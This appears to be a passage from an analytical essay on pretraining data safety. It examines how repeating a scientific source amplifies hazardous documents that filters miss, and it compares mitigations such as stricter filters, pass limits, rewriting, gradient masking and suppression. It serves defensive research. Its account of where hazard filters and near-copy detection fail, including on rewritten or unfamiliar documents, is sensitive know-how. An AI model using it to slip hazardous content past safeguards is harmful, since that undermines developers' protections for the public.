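Suppose only one document in the corpus describes a certain procedure. If the filter has 98 percent recall and makes random errors, it removes the document 49 times out of 50, and repetition then has no effect. Repetition doesn't make a miss more likely, but it makes a miss worse, because ten passes could lead to partial memorization where one pass would leave almost no trace in the model. Since all ten exposures have the same wording, the model may still be poor at adapting the procedure to a new situation.

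Now suppose 500 of the 10,000 hazardous documents state the same fact. The filter misses ten of them, and ten passes give the model 100 exposures in ten different wordings. The model learns the fact better this way than from 100 exposures to one document. But a fact that appears in so many hazardous documents may also appear in harmless text. If 1,000 permitted web pages state it once each, repeating the residual documents raises total exposures by only 9 percent, from 1,010 to 1,100. Repetition should therefore matter most for facts that several hazardous documents explain but ordinary text doesn't contain.

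If a passage repeats only early in training, the model may forget it while training on fresh text later. But the passage could still be recoverable from the model's parameters, and a developer who relied on forgetting for protection would have to give up the benefits of putting the best text last.

The risk from a model that overfits the source is harder to judge, because the model can still get better at reciting the papers it has seen. The WinoGrande result suggests that heavy repetition can make a model worse at answering a familiar question in a new form. Too many passes could therefore make a residual document easier to extract but less useful as knowledge. Developers normally try to stop before this point, so the best number of passes for learning from the source is probably more dangerous than a far higher number.

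### Whether harmless text explains what remains

A filtered model could also have dangerous capabilities that don't come from missed documents. It might combine facts or skills from harmless documents, and then neither higher recall nor fewer passes over the residual documents would help much.

The image experiments provide the clearest evidence for this. The model that produced 16.6 percent unsafe outputs had trained only on images that the classifier labeled safe. To test whether unsafe images that the classifier missed were responsible, Friedrich and colleagues applied three more classifiers and kept only images that all four labeled safe. This removed another 14.7 percent of the data, but unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6 percent. A majority of the additional classifiers had labeled just 1 percent of the original images unsafe, which seems far too few to explain the remaining unsafe outputs.

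Friedrich and colleagues further trained the filtered model on about 3,000 attractive images that the four classifiers had all labeled safe, and the share of its outputs that were unsafe rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. They suggest that the model became more capable and its images more realistic, so it could follow unsafe prompts more successfully. They think much of the unsafe output that remains after filtering comes from the model's ability to compose unsafe scenes from safe material.

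However, the training images weren't the model's only source of information, because it used a separately trained text encoder to interpret prompts. Replacing this encoder with one trained to suppress unsafe concepts lowered the filtered model's unsafe outputs to 9.6 percent. Some of the capability that remained after filtering may therefore come from the original encoder's training data, which the image filter did not cover.

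The filter comparison also included two smaller datasets of 769,000 images each. Every run had the same length, so the model went through the smaller datasets about ten times as often. The comparison is therefore the closest available test of filter strictness and repetition together.

| Filter | Distinct images | Passes | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 7.85 million | About 3 | 16.6% |
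| One classifier | 769,000 | About 33 | 15.3% |
| Four classifiers | 6.69 million | About 4 | 13.6% |
| Four classifiers | 769,000 | About 33 | 13.8% |

More passes did not noticeably increase unsafe outputs with either filter. But the smaller datasets contained fewer missed images, so each one appeared more often in training while the total number of times missed images appeared did not rise. The result fits the idea that repetition does little unless it increases the share of unsafe material. No run tested what happens when a developer upweights a source that contains missed images.

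Images are also an imperfect guide to scientific knowledge. A model that can draw a person and a wound may be able to combine them, but it can't work out an experimental result or an exact quantity just by combining familiar ideas. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works poorly against general tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require precise knowledge, and better against scientific facts that come from a small part of the training data.

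Even so, some of what filtered language models can do seems to come from permitted text. Rathi and Radford note that some text improves a capability without containing any of the knowledge a filter targets. In the protein experiments, larger models predicted viral mutations better than smaller ones, even with no viral proteins in their training data. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on documents containing deliberately false biology, their scores on the proxy test often rose. They think the documents made the models more familiar with biological concepts and so better at guessing. The test score is therefore an unreliable measure of how much a model has learned from missed documents.

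Repetition could still amplify the effect of missed documents even if dangerous capabilities can emerge from text that filters approve. Permitted papers could give a model the background to understand a field, while a missed document could supply the one detail it lacks. Repeating that document could then matter a great deal, even though most of the capability came from harmless text.

### The missing experiment

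No published language-model experiment appears to vary both a filter's recall and the repetition count in the same study. O'Brien and colleagues varied the filter but not the repetition, and Wei and colleagues varied the repetition but did not use a hazard filter. The claim that repetition amplifies residual documents is therefore an inference from separate findings. It is well supported for memorization and more speculative for usable knowledge.

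Researchers could test this directly with harmless proxy documents. They would remove none, 80 percent or 98 percent of them, then train models with one, four or 16 passes over the source. They would need to reach each number of passes both by raising the source's share of the training data and by lengthening the run, and to test the models with questions worded differently from the documents. If upweighting the source brought the scores of models trained with 98 percent of the proxies removed closer to those of the unfiltered models, it would be undermining the filter. If the gap stayed the same or widened, the filter would be at least as valuable with repetition as without it.

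## Keeping the benefit of repetition while limiting residual documents

Developers have to decide how to handle the sources they repeat before that experiment is done. The most direct precaution is to filter a source more strictly the more often the model will train on it.

### Matching the filter to the number of passes

To keep exposures at the single-pass level, the developer has to divide the filter's miss rate by the number of passes. In the example of a million papers with 1,000 hazardous ones, a miss rate of 2 percent leaves 20 of them, or 200 exposures over ten passes. Getting back to 20 exposures requires a miss rate of 0.2 percent, which leaves two papers.

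| Passes | Allowed miss rate, all exposures equal | Allowed miss rate, repeats discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.54% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.26% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.17% |

The last column uses the effective-data formula to discount later passes. That formula may not hold for rare documents, so the middle column is the safer guide.

The extra screening takes little compute when the source is small. A model uses about a third as much compute to read a token as to train on it. Suppose a screening model as large as the one in training reads all million papers, which total 10 billion tokens. In a training run of 10 trillion tokens, this adds about 0.03 percent to the compute. Reading all the training text would add about a third.

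Simpler filters use even less compute. O'Brien and colleagues used 0.83 percent of their training compute on filtering, and about 70 percent of that went into preparing examples and training the classifier, which a developer does only once. Running the classifier on the whole annealing set, rather than only the documents the word list flagged, would have used less than 0.3 percent of training compute, assuming the other documents were no longer than the flagged ones. It could also have raised recall.

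The larger drawback is the loss of harmless scientific papers. Suppose a cutoff strict enough to miss only two hazardous papers also removes 60,000 harmless ones, or 6 percent of the corpus. If the corpus keeps its share of the training run, the remaining papers get 10.6 passes instead of ten, and the corpus's effective data, calculated with the effective-data formula, falls by only about 2 percent. But if 40,000 of the removed papers come from one neighbouring field with 100,000 papers, the corpus loses 40 percent of that field's literature.

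In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) show how severe this damage can be. They tried to keep a 254-million-parameter model from learning biology from Wikipedia. A narrow filter removed only biology articles, and a broad one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. To measure the damage, they calculated how much less compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to do equally badly.

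On the neighbouring subjects, the figure was 7 percent for the narrow filter and 67 percent for the broad one. On biology itself, the figures were 95 and 96 percent, so removing three more subjects achieved very little. Real filters are rarely this crude, but the experiment suggests that a developer should look for a better classifier before accepting much lower precision.

A miss rate of 0.2 percent is also hard to verify. If a filter catches all n hazardous documents in a test, the developer can be 95 percent confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a claim of 0.2 percent therefore takes about 1,500 labelled hazardous documents with no misses. O'Brien and colleagues had 2,444 original papers in their test set, so collecting enough examples is feasible. The result would still apply only to documents that resemble the test papers.

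### Limiting how often doubtful documents repeat

A developer can also keep doubtful documents in the corpus without repeating them. After the ordinary filter, the developer applies a second, stricter one. Documents that pass both filters are repeated, and those that pass only the first are used once.

Suppose the second screen flags 50,000 of the million papers, including 15 of the 20 hazardous ones that the first filter missed. The flagged papers get one pass each, and the others get about 10.5 passes to fill the same share of the run. The model then trains on hazardous papers about 67 times in total instead of 200, and the corpus loses only about 1 percent of its value by the effective-data formula. Harmless papers flagged by mistake still contribute one pass, so less of their value is lost than if they were removed.

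Cutting the whole corpus from ten passes to four would reduce the exposures to 80, but the developer would also lose about half of the corpus's effective data. The advantage over a more selective limit is that this one applies to every missed paper, including the five that passed both screens.

Fang and colleagues developed a procedure that converts each document's score into a target number of copies. If the dataset already contains several near-copies, the procedure keeps each one with a probability of one divided by their number, so that the expected total matches the target. They used quality scores, but a developer could use hazard scores instead. To enforce a firm limit, the developer should keep exactly one version instead of relying on chance.

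Near-copies can defeat a limit on passes per document, because each version of a paper gets its own passes. Removing them prevents this and also helps in ordinary training, at least compared with leaving large groups of them in place. Fang and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. The model trained on data with the original pattern of duplicates scored 34.1 on their 22 tasks, and the one trained on data without near-copies scored 41.7.

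Random sampling from the original dataset did better still, at 44.4, because it favours documents with many copies, which tend to be good. A developer should therefore record the number of copies as a sign of quality before removing them. The performance lost by removing copies also shrinks as repetition increases. Models with 12 billion parameters scored 53.3 after one pass over data without near-copies, compared with 55.0 for ordinary data. After ten passes, the scores were 49.5 and 49.0, though the models trained without near-copies remained slightly worse on MMLU.

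The search for near-copies can improve the hazard filter too. If the filter catches one version of a paper and misses another, the developer can remove both. However, the search only finds versions with similar wording. Fang and colleagues compared short sequences of five tokens, using 14 groups of nine numerical fingerprints per document, and two documents match if all nine agree in any group. If they have a fraction s of their sequences in common, the probability of a match is

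1 − (1 − s⁹)¹⁴

The chance of matching two versions is 87 percent if they share 80 percent of their sequences, but under 3 percent if they share half. A translation or a thorough rewrite would almost always be missed.

### Replacing repeats with rewritten text

Instead of repeating a scarce source, developers can have a language model rewrite it in new words. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open model with about a trillion parameters, compares the two methods. The developers trained an early version of the model on encyclopedia text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

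| Training text | Passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9% |

A single rewritten version, repeated ten times, produced most of the gain, so clearer or more compact writing may have mattered more than variety. In the final training data, Kimi Team rewrote each corpus at most twice.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested rewriting against a stronger baseline. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, after tuning the number of passes and the weight decay. Adding 32 rewritten versions of each document lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, about the same improvement as training on 1.48 times as much original text. Joining the versions of each document into one long text raised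 this multiple to 1.64, and inserting generated explanations between the parts of the original raised it to 1.80.

When Kim and colleagues added more rewritten text, more passes over the original documents became worthwhile, so rewriting did not replace repetition in these experiments. If filters miss a hazardous document, a developer who adopts the method could train on it many times in its original form and many more times in rewritten versions.

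How much rewriting helps depends on the rewriter. In *RePro* (2025), prompting a model to rewrite web text brought little improvement over the original, while a rewriter trained for quality and faithfulness did better. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used rewriting at large scale to produce a dataset of 486 billion tokens. Not all large models are trained on rewritten text, however. Microsoft (2026) pretrained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 30 trillion tokens from human-generated sources.

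Rewriting a hazardous paper that filters missed is probably worse than repeating it. Ten versions of each of 20 missed papers give the model 200 exposures, as ten passes would, but each paper appears in ten different wordings. Lee and colleagues found that new explanations of a document improved a model's answers much more than extra copies did. Developers also rewrite text in forms that suit question answering. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), for example, describes turning web pages into conversational questions and answers.

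Kimi Team checked that each rewritten passage kept the meaning of its source. Such a check preserves hazardous content as well as harmless content. Rewriting may still lose some detail. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the rewritten documents averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals, and were generally less detailed. A rewriting model might also refuse to process a dangerous paper, but one with good knowledge of the subject could add explanations that the paper lacks.

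Screening the rewritten text gives the developer more chances to catch a missed paper. The best approach is to remove all versions of a paper, including the original, if the filter flags at least two. The table shows how this would work with ten versions if the filter judged each one independently.

| Document | Chance of flagging each version | Chance of removing the group |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, near the cutoff | 50% | 98.9% |
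| Hazardous, on a subject the filter doesn't recognise | 2% | 1.6% |
| Harmless | 2% | 1.6% |

Under these assumptions, screening solves the problem only for borderline documents, because the filter classifies every version of an unfamiliar one as harmless. In practice, the filter's judgments of different versions of the same document would be correlated, so the gain for borderline documents would be smaller. A developer who rewrites a scientific source should therefore apply the strictest filter before rewriting as well as after.

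### Confining hazardous knowledge to a removable part

All these measures depend on finding the hazardous documents. Shilov and colleagues designed selective gradient masking to work even when the classifier misses some of them. The method is a form of gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. A gradient shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and training uses it to update the parameters. Gradient masking sets some of these values to zero, so that a passage changes only part of the network. It works as follows:

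1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer. In the Wikipedia model, this was one of 32 attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token separately.
2. For text with a hazardous label, the whole network makes the predictions, but training changes only the reserved part.
3. For text with a confident harmless label, training switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
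4. All other text, including the hazardous documents that the classifier missed, can update the whole network.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes most of what they stored.

The model tends to store what it learns from missed documents in the reserved part, as it does with labelled ones. By the time it reaches a missed document, the reserved part has already learned patterns that help predict similar text. Training strengthens those patterns, and because they already predict some of the text, the rest of the network probably has less to learn.

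Shilov and colleagues checked this in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. When they turned masking off and measured the gradients, Spanish text produced much larger relative changes in the reserved part than elsewhere. But the rest of the network responded only slightly less to Spanish than to English, so gradient size doesn't fully explain why the rest of the network learned so little Spanish.

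They then hid some of the Spanish labels to simulate a poor classifier. With 20 percent of the Spanish text unlabelled, a 64-million-parameter model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, its Spanish ability was about that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7 percent of the unlabelled total. This ratio, which they call leakage, stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

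With an ordinary filter, leakage is 100 percent by definition, because the model learns from missed text as it would from any other text. If leakage of 1 percent applied to the 20 missed papers, their 200 exposures would have about the same effect as two. But Spanish is a much easier test than hazardous science, since the two languages share few words.

The Wikipedia experiment was more realistic because it used the errors of a real topic classifier. After deletion, the masked model only matched the biology knowledge of an unfiltered model trained with about 1 percent of the compute, compared with 5 percent for the narrow filter. Damage to neighbouring subjects was 38 percent with masking, 7 percent with the narrow filter and 67 percent with the broad filter. Restoring the missing biology took 92 million tokens of further training on the subject after either masking or broad filtering, but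 only 13 million after a method that removes knowledge once training is finished.

Shilov and colleagues estimate that masking reduces general knowledge by as much as cutting training compute by about 6 percent, or 5 percent in a more detailed breakdown. Masking compares worse with filtering, because the filtered models trained on other text in the freed steps. The narrow filter improved general knowledge by as much as 10 percent more compute would have. Masking is therefore a poor choice for a developer whose filter misses almost nothing. But in the language experiment, masking removed more Spanish than filtering at nearly every level of recall below 100 percent, and its advantage was largest when the classifier caught 40 to 80 percent of the Spanish text.

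The largest model had only 254 million parameters, and the bilingual models made a single pass over their data. More passes over labelled documents might strengthen the role of the network's reserved part, but more passes over a document the filter missed might give the rest of the network time to memorize its wording. These effects matter because the main reason to use masking on a repeated source is that the documents the filter misses are repeated too.

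### Training against the removed documents

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use the documents that a filter removes to suppress what the model learns from the documents that remain. They ranked the documents in FineWeb-Edu by medical content and removed the most medical 20 percent of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step to raise the model's loss on text from the most medical 5 percent. This adds 2 percent to the number of training steps.

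The table gives the measured amount of medical text, in millions of tokens, needed to restore a model's medical knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model, judged by its loss on PubMed papers.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
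| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression increased the amount by a factor of about 20. It did limited damage to other knowledge, though more to biology than to general subjects. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 200 full-length papers, and twenty missed papers repeated ten times also come to 2 million tokens. Those repeated papers should have much less effect if they are spread across pretraining and suppression continues throughout, but a large relative gain doesn't by itself make missed documents harmless.

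Glarou and Jaggi point out that classifier errors affect this method in two ways. A missed document stays in the ordinary training data and is absent from the suppression set, so suppression can counteract it only by generalising from similar documents. A harmless document that the classifier ranks too highly is removed from the ordinary training data, and if it ranks in the top 5 percent, the model also trains against it.

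There is some evidence that suppression generalises, since suppression on web pages also made the models worse on PubMed papers and medical exam questions. When the researchers left all the medical documents in the smallest model's training data, suppression still made medical knowledge harder to restore. They warn that a larger model might have enough capacity to keep the knowledge anyway. They did not vary the classifier's accuracy, so it remains unknown how much suppression weakens the effect of a missed document, especially one the model sees ten times.

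### When nobody knows what the filter missed

The table compares how well each measure handles residual documents that score just below the cutoff and those unlike any of the developer's labelled examples.

| Measure | Document near the cutoff | Unfamiliar document | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter filter | Likely removal | Little effect | Harmless papers in neighbouring fields |
| One pass for doubtful documents | One exposure | Little effect | Fewer passes over some harmless papers |
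| Fewer passes for the whole source | Fewer exposures | Fewer exposures | Less benefit from the source |
| Rewriting, with screening by group | Likely removal | More usable knowledge | Compute for rewriting |
| Gradient masking | Much less retained in small tests | Depends on resemblance to labelled text | About 6 percent of compute |
| Suppression | Probably less retained | Depends on resemblance to suppressed text | Some damage to neighbouring fields |

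Gradient masking has the best evidence of working on documents that filters miss, because Shilov and colleagues hid some labels and measured the result. But they hid the labels at random, so the missed text resembled the labelled text. If a filter missed an entire subject, masking and suppression would have few related examples to work from.

Making fewer passes is the only measure in the table that doesn't depend on such a resemblance. Repeating the source early in training, when the model is more likely to forget it, also requires no knowledge of what the filter missed, but the developer loses the benefit of saving good text for the end.

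The developer can limit repetition differently for each scientific field. Mathematics papers could keep their extra passes, while papers in fields close to a dangerous subject could get three or four. This might lose little of the benefit of repetition, because three or four passes worked best for medical text in Li and colleagues' experiments.
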